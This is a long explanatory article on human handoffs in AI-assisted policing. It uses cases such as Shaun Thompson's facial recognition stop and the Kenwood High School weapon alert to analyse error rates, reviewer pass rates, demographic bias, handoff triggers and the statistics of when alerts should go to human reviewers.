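# Human handoff rules for AI-assisted policing: when operators must take over from automated detection, and how handoffs should be recorded

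## What is a human handoff in AI-assisted policing?

A human handoff in AI-assisted policing is the point at which responsibility for the next decision passes from detection software to a person, or from one person to another. Police forces in the United Kingdom and the United States use such software to detect faces, number plates, gunshots and visible weapons. When the software issues an alert, someone must decide whether to look more closely, send officers, stop a person or make an arrest. Handoff rules set out who makes each decision, what they must check first and what they must record.

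On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past a Metropolitan Police facial recognition camera near London Bridge station. Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols London streets to keep young people out of gang violence. The software compared his face with those on a police list and found a high similarity to his brother's. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. Officers stopped Thompson. They doubted that he was the man on the list, but they questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, and they let him go after checking the Police National Computer for information about his brother. Thompson later challenged the force's policy in the High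 Court, and the judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), describes the stop.

The software's mistake was understandable, since brothers often look alike. Most of what Thompson objected to came afterwards, when officers chose to approach him, carry on despite their doubts and demand fingerprints. Either a more accurate camera or a better rule about what officers should do when they doubt a match might have spared him the stop.

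An alert, like the one that led to Thompson's stop, is a message from a detection system that it may have found what it was set to look for. Facial recognition software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold chosen by the police. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but more misses. The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 on the day of Thompson's stop and raised it to 0.64 that July. A reviewer is the person who examines an alert before anyone acts on it. An engagement is an officer's approach to someone because of an alert, short of arrest.

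A false alert concerns a person, vehicle or event that is not what the system was looking for. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which sets common definitions for forces in England and Wales, classifies these errors by when somebody notices them. It uses "false alert" when the operator rejects the match by comparing the images, and "confirmed false alert" when officers discover the error only after engaging the person, as in Thompson's case. Neither category covers errors that nobody discovers.

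### What the systems take in and put out

Live facial recognition takes video of people passing a camera, turns each face into a set of numbers, and compares it with a watchlist of people the system is searching for. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes the output as a pair of images, one from the camera and one from the watchlist, which officers compare before deciding whether to approach the person. The system blurs the faces of people who trigger no alert and deletes their biometric data immediately. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition in March 2026.

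Retrospective facial recognition starts from a stored image of an unknown person, such as one from a doorbell camera or a witness's phone. In Britain the software searches the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, and returns a list of the most similar images. A trained operator decides whether any image is a match and passes a likely match to an investigating officer, who makes further checks. The operator has more time than an officer on the street but a harder visual task, because the software offers several candidates.

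Number-plate readers photograph vehicles, convert the plate into text and check the text against a list of vehicles of interest. The American supplier Flock Safety says in its *License Plate Reader Policy* that its system collects pictures of the plate and vehicle, the plate number and state, the vehicle's colour and make, the time and the camera's location. It tells users to confirm the computer's reading before acting on it. That check catches misread characters, but not a correctly read plate that should not be on the list or a listed car that somebody else is driving. The College of Policing's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* (2013) addresses both problems. It says that reliable intelligence must support every marker placed on a vehicle, and that investigators should remember that the data track the vehicle, not an individual.

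Gunshot sensors use several microphones to pick up loud, sudden sounds and work out their location from the differences in arrival time. SoundThinking, which sells the best-known system, says in its *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* that an algorithm classifies the sound and a company employee then confirms that it was gunfire before police are alerted. The alert reaches an emergency call centre or a patrol officer's phone within 60 seconds of the shot. It gives a location and sometimes notes automatic fire or several shooters, but it does not identify anyone. *Police Technology*, from the Illinois state agency ICJIA, notes that fireworks, backfiring cars and helicopters can set off false reports.

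Video weapon detectors analyse feeds from existing security cameras and flag objects that look like guns. They send an image and a location for a person to verify. Who verifies the alert depends on the supplier and the customer. ZeroEyes' *Visual Firearm Detection* describes review by the company's own analysts. Omnilert, a rival, lets customers use its reviewers or have school officials monitor the alerts, Education Week (2025) reported.

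### The chain from detection to arrest

Although these systems differ, they lead to the same sequence of steps. Software detects something, a reviewer examines the alert, someone dispatches officers, the officers engage a person, and they may then search or arrest that person. Each step needs its own decision, and the grounds for one do not automatically justify the next. For example, an image that justifies sending a patrol car may not justify handcuffing someone.

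Suppliers publish figures for different steps in this process. ZeroEyes reports that between January and October 2026 its software analysed more than seven trillion video frames, that it sent customers 4,659 notifications, and that police or security staff made more than 160 "apprehensions". The company counts anyone physically stopped or detained in connection with an alert as an apprehension, whether or not an arrest or charge followed.

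The links can also merge or occur in a different order. At a live facial recognition deployment, officers stand near the camera, so they need hardly any dispatch, and the officer who reviews an alert may also approach the person. South Wales and Gwent police use a phone app to identify people who cannot or will not give their names. In that case the engagement comes first, because the officer is already speaking to the person when the software runs its search.

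In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and noted that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Police detection systems automate most of the acquiring and much of the analysis, and leave the choice and the action to people. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and that it can create new demands for coordination.

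Those demands were at the centre of an incident at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. The county's schools run Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras. Trained staff in the school system's safety department validate or cancel each alert, and they notify police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations for awareness. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out the sequence:

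- At 7:04 p.m. the software issued an alert.
- By 7:06 two school safety managers and a safe-schools official from the county police had reviewed it and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- At 7:23 the first patrol officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

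WMAR reported that officers came with guns drawn and handcuffed and searched a student. The object was a bag of chips. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal did not know about the cancellation when she raised the alarm.

The software handed the alert to reviewers successfully within two minutes. The failure came in the handoffs between people, starting with someone who, under the procedure, received information but had no decision to make. She acted as many people would if they learned there might be a gun at their school. The police as an organisation also knew about the cancellation, since one of the three people who made it worked with the department whose first officer reached the school 17 minutes later.

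A handoff can also move from one organization to another as a system develops. ShotSpotter, the company now called SoundThinking, installed its first gunshot sensors in 1996 and for years left the review of possible gunshots to local police and emergency dispatchers. It added its own reviewers in 2011, according to the Associated Press investigation *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*. A person still checks the sound, but that person now works for the supplier, which treats some of its training and operating materials as trade secrets.

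Technology scholars also use the word "handoff" for a change in a system's design. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2020) use it to mean replacing one type of component in a system with another, typically a person with a machine. They reject the assumption that a system's ethics and politics stay the same when the replacement performs the same function. This kind of handoff happens when someone redesigns a system, whereas an operational handoff happens every time an alert arrives. The two are related because each redesign determines who receives the next alert.

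### Oversight, overrides and sign-offs

General oversight means supervising a system over time. Under the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024, a "Silver Commander" must ensure that a facial recognition deployment remains necessary and proportionate, and has absolute discretion to suspend or end it. This power applies to the operation as a whole. The officer comparing two photographs must still decide whether to stop the man in front of her, so a force can supervise its deployments conscientiously but handle individual alerts badly.

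An override reverses a system's output. AP found that ShotSpotter gives its reviewers broad discretion to overrule the algorithm's decision about whether a sound is a gunshot. An override is only one possible result of a handoff, because reviewers take over just as fully when they check the output properly and agree with it. An override also doesn't guarantee that everyone later in the process will stop, as the Kenwood cancellation showed.

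A formal sign-off is harder to spot, because on paper it looks like a handoff. Chiodo and colleagues (2025) use computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, to separate three ways of placing a person in an automated process:

- *Trivial monitoring:* a person watches, but the output does not depend on them.
- *A single endpoint action:* the machine does its work and puts one question to a person, whose answer settles the matter.
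- *Involved interaction:* the machine can consult the person repeatedly and use each answer in what it does next.

A weapon alert that a reviewer must validate or cancel belongs in the middle category. But if the reviewer validates every alert without opening the image, the output no longer depends on the reviewer and the process becomes trivial monitoring, even though a human decision is still logged each time. A handoff is genuine only if the person has something to examine, time to examine it and the authority to reject the system's output.

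### The four parts of a handoff rule

A complete handoff rule has four parts. It defines the trigger, which is the event that requires a person to take over. It names who has the authority to decide, as distinct from those who are only notified. It states the required check, or what that person must examine before deciding. It also sets a default for when nobody responds. The London and Baltimore County procedures include most of these parts.

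| Part of the rule | Metropolitan Police, live facial recognition (September 2024 policy) | Baltimore County schools, weapon alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Similarity score above the threshold | Object with the characteristics of a firearm |
| Person with authority | Engagement officer, with the operator's support | Trained staff of the school safety department |
| Required check | Compare the images; consider whether the person's appearance, the system or the surroundings influenced the alert | Review the alert, then validate or cancel it |
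| Default if nobody responds | None in the paragraphs on review that the court quotes | None in the published account |

The default, meaning what the system does if nobody responds, is easy to leave out because people who write procedures tend to picture somebody at the desk. Older research on automation shows most clearly why it matters. Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* gave rise to a ten-level scale that runs from a human doing everything to a computer acting alone. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. A reviewer who answers promptly would hardly notice the difference. But if the reviewer has stepped away, a level-five system takes no action on an alert, while a level-six system sends officers once the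 veto period ends.

Some suppliers reduce their dependence on any one person answering. ZeroEyes sends a verified weapon alert to the customer's phones and computers, then telephones contacts at the site to confirm that they received it, while a second operator calls the emergency centre. An unanswered phone at the site therefore does not delay the police, but a mistake by the company's analyst can also reach the police before anyone at the site can correct it.

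A rule also has to cover the reviewer who responds but remains unsure. Under the Metropolitan Police policy, officers must not engage someone automatically because of an alert, but the "general expectation" is that they will engage, subject to the officer's review and a risk assessment. This favours approaching the person in doubtful cases. The policy is stricter about arrest, search and detention. Officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for any of these, and should make further enquiries first. There is an exception if the person does not comply and the officer honestly believes that an arrest or detention cannot wait. The officer may then make these enquiries afterwards, as soon as is reasonably practicable, and must then review the decision without unnecessary delay.

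## Why is an accurate detector not enough?

Live facial recognition in London rarely flags the wrong person. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and received 2,077 alerts, of which it classed 2,067 as true and ten as false. These figures cover only the software's alerts. How often officers approach the wrong person also depends on how well reviewers reject false alerts. Officers should also trust an alert less when fewer people on the watchlist pass the camera, because a larger share of alerts will then be false.

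### Two ways to count the same errors

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the force's false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is the ten false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Dividing them by the number of alerts instead gives about 0.5%, or one in 208 alerts. Both rates are correct, though the second is more than a thousand times higher.

A commuter deciding whether to worry about the camera wants to know the rate of false alerts per face scanned, because she does not know whether she will set it off. An officer who receives an alert already knows that the camera has flagged someone, so he wants to know what share of alerts are false. Counting the millions of people who walked past without an alert does little to help him judge whether the camera has flagged the right person.

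The choice of denominator can make almost any error rate look small. ZeroEyes' software analysed seven trillion video frames, so even a thousand false notifications would be one for every seven billion frames.

The latest annual report on the Metropolitan Police's list of facial recognition documents is for 2025. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gave a newer count in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. He said more than three million faces had passed the cameras in the previous year, with 12 false alerts. That is about 0.0004% of faces, close to the earlier rate.

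A true alert means that the software found the right person, but that person may not be someone police should arrest. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the London deployments led to 962 arrests, fewer than half the number of true alerts.

Some alerts also stay unresolved. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed true alerts. Over five deployments in Manchester city centre between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, the force logged 55 alerts from about 114,000 faces. It classed none as false, but left three of the "true" alerts unconfirmed. If those three were mistakes, about 5% of the alerts would be false. Of the 52 confirmed alerts, 14 led to an arrest and 13 to no action.

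### The dispute over Western Australia's error rate

Police in Western Australia trialled live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026, in 100 deployments at 43 locations. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts, 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. It gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the share of scanned faces that produced an incorrect alert. A reader could easily take it for a share of alerts, because it appears in brackets after the total number of alerts and the number that were incorrect. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) uses the same totals to calculate that about 3.1% of alerts, or one in 32, were incorrect.

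Critics object that counting everyone scanned makes the error rate look tiny, because most of those people were not on the watchlist. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, sets out this argument. The critics are right that 0.00065% is a poor guide to how far an officer should trust an alert. But false alerts harm the people who are not on the list, and for them one error in about 153,000 faces is relevant and fairly reassuring. The force should have published both percentages.

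Neither percentage includes misses. A camera that overlooked half the people on its watchlist could still have produced the same nine errors, so the force's figures alone do not establish the "high level of system accuracy" that it describes. The arrest total is also hard to interpret because, as EconoTimes points out, the force did not specify how many of the 122 arrests followed directly from alerts.

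The Western Australian system made about twice as many errors per face as London's, but the share of its alerts that were false was about six times as high. Most of the difference is because it produced fewer true alerts, one for every 4,900 faces compared with one for roughly every 1,500 in London.

### What happens when few wanted people pass

Statisticians call this a base-rate effect: how much a positive result means depends on how common the thing is that the test looks for. Suppose a force scans 4.6 million faces, and its software wrongly flags 0.0003% of them. It will receive about 14 false alerts (4,600,000 × 0.000003 = 13.8), however many wanted people are in the crowd. The number of true alerts depends on how many people on the watchlist pass the camera and what fraction of them the software recognises. So:

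share of alerts that are false = false alerts ÷ (false alerts + watchlisted people who pass × fraction recognised)

If the software recognises every one of them, the results are as follows.

| Watchlisted people who pass | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 14 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 14 | 41% |
| 0 | 14 | 100% |

The software is the same in every row. An officer can treat an alert as very probably right when there are 5,000 wanted people in the crowd, but when there are only 20, the officer should expect about two in five alerts to be wrong, or nearly half if the software recognises only 15 of the 20.

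In the Western Australian trial, alerts were unusually rare at the Perth Royal Show. Over three deployments there, cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 elsewhere in the trial. The force does not say how many of the trial's nine errors happened at the show. If errors occurred at the same rate per face throughout the trial, one or two would have happened there, making up about 10% of the show's alerts, compared with less than 3% elsewhere.

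*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which yielded one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The false match rate per face was below 0.0002%, lower than the Metropolitan Police's. A force that reported only that rate could present the trial as its most accurate deployment.

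This affects how handoff rules should be worded. Officers who have come to expect alerts to be nearly always right, after working at busy deployments with large watchlists, may trust them too much at a railway station where hardly anyone on the list appears.

### What the reviewer adds

A false alert becomes a wrong engagement only if a reviewer lets it through. The pass rate is the share of false alerts that a reviewer wrongly lets through, so:

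wrong engagements = false alerts × pass rate

If reviewers pass 50% of 14 false alerts, the result is seven wrong engagements, compared with an average of 0.7 if they pass 5%. A force with the weaker reviewers could also reach 0.7 by buying software that produced a tenth as many false alerts.

Police forces rarely publish pass rates, but a few reports allow a rough estimate. London's cameras wrongly flagged ten people in 2024–25. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. If reviewers rejected the four alerts, the pass rate was 60%, though with only ten cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. In the Metropolitan Police's Croydon pilot, more than 470,000 people passed the camera and one set off a false alert. Officers spoke to that person too, according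 to Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*. In Western Australia, the police commissioner said officers had spoken to all nine people the system wrongly flagged, CaraComp reports, which would be a pass rate of 100%.

The way forces work explains some of these rates, which look alarming beside 0.0003%. Western Australian officers assess an alert and then verify it by talking to the person. A force may also leave out alerts that a reviewer dismissed at the screen, so that every error it reports involved a conversation. None of these reports describes a wrongful arrest. The formula counts a short question and Thompson's treatment near London Bridge as one wrong engagement each, although they are very different experiences. To learn its true pass rate, a force would have to test reviewers with alerts it knows are false.

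### Why human and machine errors coincide

The error rate of the whole process equals the software's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's usual error rate only if the two errors are independent, meaning that the software's mistake on a face makes the reviewer no more likely to be mistaken about it. If the errors are independent, a camera that wrongly flags three people in a million and a reviewer who misjudges one pair of faces in 20 would have a combined error rate of 0.15 in a million.

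The software's errors and the reviewer's errors are unlikely to be independent. The software's false alerts tend to fall on people who closely resemble somebody on the watchlist, and a close resemblance also misleads human reviewers. Thompson and his brother are a clear example. A dim or angled image can mislead both, because the reviewer looks at the same picture that the software scored. The pass rate in the formula must therefore be measured on pairs that the software gets wrong. A reviewer's score on ordinary pairs of strangers will usually make the process look more accurate than it is.

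As a hypothetical example, suppose ten of the 14 false alerts show people who only loosely resemble the watchlist image, and reviewers pass 5% of those. The other four show close lookalikes, and reviewers pass 80%. The expected number of wrong engagements is 0.5 from the loose resemblances and 3.2 from the lookalikes, or 3.7 in total. If reviewers passed 5% of all 14 alerts, the expected number would be 0.7.

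The force then raises its threshold. This removes eight of the ten loose resemblances but only one of the four lookalikes, whose similarity scores are higher. False alerts fall by nearly two-thirds, from 14 to five, but wrong engagements fall by only about one-third, from 3.7 to 2.5. The pass rate rises from 26% to 50% although the reviewers are as good as before. It rises because the software now rejects most of the easy cases and leaves reviewers with mostly hard ones, but a force could easily mistake this for a decline in its staff's performance.

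More accurate software may also change how reviewers behave. An officer in London who saw every alert in 2024–25 would have seen about 207 true alerts for each false one. The officer would then have good reason to believe the next alert, but little practice in rejecting one.

Noticing the difference may not be enough, either. The officers who stopped Thompson doubted that he was the man on the list but went ahead anyway. The formula counts a false alert the same way whether the reviewer believes it or doubts it and still acts on it. A rule that tells officers what to do when in doubt can therefore lower the pass rate even if they get no better at spotting mismatches.

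### The cost of dismissing true alerts

A reviewer could achieve a pass rate of zero by rejecting everything, but the force would then catch nobody. True alerts have their own formula:

lost true alerts = true alerts × share wrongly dismissed

True alerts greatly outnumber false ones in London, so dismissing even a small share of them can mean losing many. Suppose a stricter check had cut the pass rate for false alerts there from 60% to 10%, but also made reviewers dismiss 2% of true alerts. It would have spared five of the ten people whom the software wrongly flagged, and lost about 41 of the 2,067 true alerts. Some of those 41 might have concerned people with minor conditions to check, but others could have involved serious offences. The force says that over a quarter of its 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rapists.

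The same stricter check looks better in a crowd with 20 wanted people and 14 false alerts. It would cut the share of false alerts that pass review from 50% to 10%, sparing five or six people a wrong engagement, and would dismiss 2% of true alerts, losing fewer than one wanted person on average. A force that sets one standard of review for every deployment will be too strict at some or too lenient at others.

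Correct alerts that reviewers dismiss are also harder to find than false alerts that officers act on. An officer who approaches the wrong person usually learns of the mistake within minutes. If a reviewer dismisses a correct alert, the person walks on, and the force may log the alert as false. The four people whom London officers did not stop may all have been innocent, but nobody checked their identity on the street. Forces therefore get more feedback about trusting alerts too much than about doubting them too much, even though both errors have victims.

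A second photograph or a clearer camera image can help a reviewer both reject false alerts and accept true ones. The trade-off between these goals is greatest when the reviewer has the same two images as before and has only become more suspicious.

### Who bears a weak handoff

Software errors may affect some groups more than others, and a weak review then carries that imbalance into police action. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database for the face of an unknown suspect. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), at the setting police use, the algorithm returned the true match in over 99% of searches for people whose image was in the database.

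If the suspect has no image in the database, every face the software returns belongs to somebody else, however good its hit rate. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, and the summary does not estimate how many are for people who are not in the database. Even a successful search may return wrong faces alongside the right one. The 99% figure measures how often the software finds a suspect who is in the database, and does not measure how many innocent people it returns.

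The laboratory found that in "a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. The Home Office summary does not name the groups, state the threshold or give error rates by ethnicity and sex, so readers cannot tell how large the bias is. Such gaps can be large in facial recognition generally. CaraComp refers to research, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, in which false match rates differed between groups by a factor of ten and sometimes a hundred.

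Suppose the software wrongly proposes ten people from one group and 100 from another. Reviewers who pass 5% of these false matches would let through an average of 0.5 people from the first group and five from the second. If they passed 50%, they would let through five and 50. The ratio between the groups would stay the same, but 45 of the 49.5 additional errors would fall on the second group. Reviewers could cancel the imbalance only by passing false matches from the second group at a tenth of the rate for the first, and nothing in the procedure would make them do that.

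The Home Office relies heavily on review to contain the problem. A trained operator must assess each result by eye, an investigating officer then reviews it, and police must seek corroboration, meaning evidence independent of the match. After the tests, police reissued training and guidance to remind users of these safeguards. The officer's review adds some protection, but it is not fully independent because the operator has already called the image a match. Corroboration offers more protection because a witness or a phone record will not repeat an error caused by two faces looking alike. The Home Office also bought a replacement algorithm, which it says police can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue.

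London's live system raises a similar question on a much smaller scale. Eight of the ten people it wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were black. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing" in the group's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025). According to the BBC, the force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

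Whether ten false alerts can show a bias depends on the racial make-up of the crowd that passed the cameras. If half the crowd was black and the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of the ten false alerts would concern black people about one time in 20. If a quarter was black, the chance would be about one in 2,400. The force deletes the biometric data of people who trigger no alert, so it would have to estimate the crowd's make-up by other means. Without that estimate, the force cannot rule out bias by pointing to the small sample. EconoTimes found that Western Australian police published no breakdown of their alerts or errors by demographic group.

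### How far better software helps

Better software has already greatly reduced errors. Tom's Hardware's *UK Police's Facial Recognition Systems Are Wrong Up To 98%* describes a Big Brother Watch report that found the Metropolitan Police's experimental system was wrong 98% of the time. In a separate set of police deployments, University of Essex researchers cited by CaraComp found that 14 of the 22 matches that led to stops were inaccurate. By 2024–25, about 0.5% of alerts in London were false. Even if reviewers had approved every alert that year, they would have sent officers to only ten wrong people.

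Some warnings about false alarms in crowds now overstate the risk for the best live systems. IT Brief Australia reported an example from Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, in which 100,000 people pass through a transport hub. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 100 false alarms. London's recent rate would produce about one for every 300,000 people.

Better software explains only part of the fall from 98%, however. A force can also lower the share of alerts that are false by using a larger watchlist or by choosing places where more people on the list are likely to pass, since both add true alerts. The rate of false alerts per face is the better measure of how much the software has improved.

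A more accurate detector also doesn't change the decisions people make after an alert. *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, published by Biometric Update, recounts a Washington Post investigation that found American police regularly used facial recognition as the sole basis for arrests. More accurate matching would make fewer of those arrests wrong, but officers would still make them without corroboration. A more accurate detector also would not have changed events at Kenwood High School, where police came even though reviewers had cancelled the alert within two minutes.

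The number of false alerts also depends on how many faces a force scans. If a force halves its software's error rate per face but scans twice as many people, it will receive as many false alerts as before, and with the same reviewers it will approach as many wrong people. The Metropolitan Police responded to its 2025 results by planning more deployments each week.

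## When should a rule require a human to take over?

The simplest rule is to send every alert to a person. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from an American forensic science standards body, requires a trained person to adjudicate every alert. London could easily follow this rule, since 2,077 alerts in a year is fewer than six a day. But the rule doesn't specify how careful the review should be, whether one reviewer is enough before an arrest, or whether a patrol car may set off during the review. Forces need more specific triggers to settle those questions.

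### Six kinds of trigger

**The consequence of the next step**

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which covers a railway pilot, bars officers from arresting, searching or detaining someone on an alert alone, as the Metropolitan Police does. This rule works well when the steps are distinct. But in Thompson's case, a conversation became a demand for fingerprints and then a threat of arrest, with no obvious point at which to start a new check. The rule should therefore name the acts that count as a new step, such as preventing someone from leaving or drawing a weapon.

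**Low confidence or poor input.** British Transport Police normally puts only custody photographs on its watchlist. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to life, a senior commander may add a CCTV still after weighing the urgency against the extra false alerts a poor image may cause. The force may therefore use its worst images in its most dangerous cases, when officers are under the most pressure to act quickly. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that the director, Lindsey Chiswick, suggested police could lower the match threshold during an emergency such as a terrorist attack. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the force's algorithm at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, it found more false matches, and the software wrongly matched black people more often than others. A force that lowers its threshold in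 an emergency should tell reviewers and ask for more corroboration before officers use force.

A rule should require a human to take over when conditions fall outside those in which the system was tested. Dim light, glare and rain affect facial recognition, and British Transport Police warns that a busy crowd can cause both misses and false alerts. Dusk is a hard case because the light fades gradually while the software keeps issuing scores in the usual format. A dense crowd is harder still because, if the software misses people, it sends no alert to trigger a handoff. Staff must therefore watch the light and the crowd themselves. The force already sends volunteers past the camera at the start of a deployment to check whether the system recognises them, and it could repeat this test when conditions change.

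A rule should require a human to take over when the subject or place is sensitive. A system can mark alerts for children on the watchlist, because the police know their ages. But it can't mark an alert in which it mistakes a 15-year-old passer-by for an adult on the list, so the reviewer has to check the camera image for signs of youth. A place can also become sensitive during a deployment. British Transport Police asks the authorising officer to consider whether a deployment might discourage people from joining a protest. If a march changes its route and passes the camera, someone has to reconsider this on the day, before any alert arrives.

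**Disagreement between reviewers.** Suppose two reviewers each pass 10% of false alerts and dismiss 2% of true ones, and their errors are independent. If both must agree before officers act, they will pass 1% of false alerts and dismiss about 4% of true ones. If either can send officers, they will pass 19% of false alerts and dismiss almost no true ones. A force could reasonably let either reviewer send an officer to look, but require both to agree before an armed stop. A second reviewer will help less with close lookalikes, which tend to fool both reviewers, and when they already know the first reviewer's answer.

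**A run of false alerts.** British Transport Police's policy suggests that false alerts should normally amount to no more than 0.1% of the faces scanned. That limit is far too high to use as a trigger for a modern system, since it would have allowed 114 false alerts in Manchester's five deployments, which produced only 55 alerts of any kind. If a system wrongly flags three faces in a million, a deployment that scans 20,000 people will have two or more false alerts only about once in 600 times, so two are a good reason to investigate. If both involve the same watchlist photograph, removing that entry may be enough. Otherwise, the fault may lie in the camera or the software, and a commander may need to suspend the deployment. Computer Weekly reported that Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition altogether after identifying risks of inaccuracy and bias.

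### The reject option

Statisticians have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, analysed when such a machine should decline to classify an unclear character. His 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* examined the balance between errors and refusals. Statisticians now use the term "reject option" for the choice to refuse. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the problem with a fixed penalty for refusing. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for a refusal, the machine should answer only when its best answer has a probability of at least 1 − *c* of being correct. When *c* is 0.1, that threshold is 90%.

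Police alerts involve two kinds of error with different costs. As an illustration, suppose that acting on a false alert costs 100, dismissing a true one costs 20, and a review that is always right costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the alert is true, the expected costs are:

- act without review: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- dismiss without review: 20 × *p*
- send to a reviewer: 1

Dismissing an alert has the lowest expected loss when *p*, the probability that the alert is true, is below 5%, and acting on it has the lowest when *p* is above 99%. A person should review every alert in between. For example, an alert with an even chance of being true has an expected loss of 50 if acted on, 10 if dismissed and 1 if reviewed.

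Now suppose the next step is an armed stop, and a wrongful one counts as a loss of 10,000. The upper limit rises to 99.99%, because acting without review would produce a larger average loss than reviewing every alert, even with only one error in 5,000. The lower limit stays at 5% only if missing a true alert still counts as a loss of 20. If missing a gunman also counts as a loss of 10,000, the lower limit falls to 0.01%, and a person has to review almost every alert.

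About 99.5% of London's facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were true. Under the original assumptions, the software could therefore send officers to the average alert without any review. That conclusion depends heavily on setting the harm of a wrongful stop at 100. Perfect review of London's alerts would be worthwhile if a wrongful stop were worse than the effort of about 208 reviews, which is about 35 minutes of a reviewer's time at ten seconds per review. A stop like Thompson's seems clearly worse than that, so the alerts should be reviewed.

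### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Real reviewers make mistakes, which add to the cost of a review:

cost of review = 1 + 100 × pass rate × (1 − *p*) + 20 × share of true alerts wrongly dismissed × *p*

The table uses the original costs and shows how the limits move.

| Reviewer | Software dismisses below | Software acts above |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 5% | 99% |
| Passes 10% of false alerts, dismisses 2% of true ones | 37% | 98.5% |
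| Passes 50% of false alerts, dismisses 2% of true ones | 73% | 97% |

When reviewers are careless, fewer alerts are worth reviewing. The range narrows at both ends, but mostly at the bottom, among the doubtful alerts. Careless reviewers approve so many false alerts that dropping a doubtful one is better than showing it to them. Unless a force with weak reviewers improves its review, it must therefore give up many true alerts or accept many wrongful stops.

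Chow's rule puts a fixed price on refusing and ignores how well the person who takes over will do. A newer method called learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the person's accuracy into account. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule, which is to hand over a case if:

probability that the person is right about this case ≥ probability that the software is right about it

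This version treats all errors as equally bad, so a police force would have to weight each kind of error by how bad it is, as above. The force would also need to estimate the reviewer's accuracy on each type of case, because a reviewer who is good at judging clear daylight images may be no better than the software at judging dim ones.

Most earlier work assumed that a person's accuracy stays the same all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and defers to that person less when accuracy falls. It beat the standard method on three tasks, including reading chest X-rays.

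*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person who improves during a short warm-up and then tires as cases accumulate. In one example, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%. The system learns when to hand cases to the person while keeping their total workload between a lower and an upper limit.

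Both teams tested their systems on simulated people, so the results don't show how quickly a police reviewer tires. When the person's accuracy drops, these systems give more decisions to the software. In policing, the reviewer is there to catch the software's mistakes, so a tired reviewer should instead hand over to a fresh one.

### Scores that are not probabilities

All these limits apply to the probability that an alert is true, but facial recognition software produces a similarity score. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of a match. According to Biometric Update, the National Physical Laboratory's tests suggested that a threshold of 0.6 would give the Metropolitan Police about one false alert for every 6,000 faces. At 0.64, the tests produced no false alerts.

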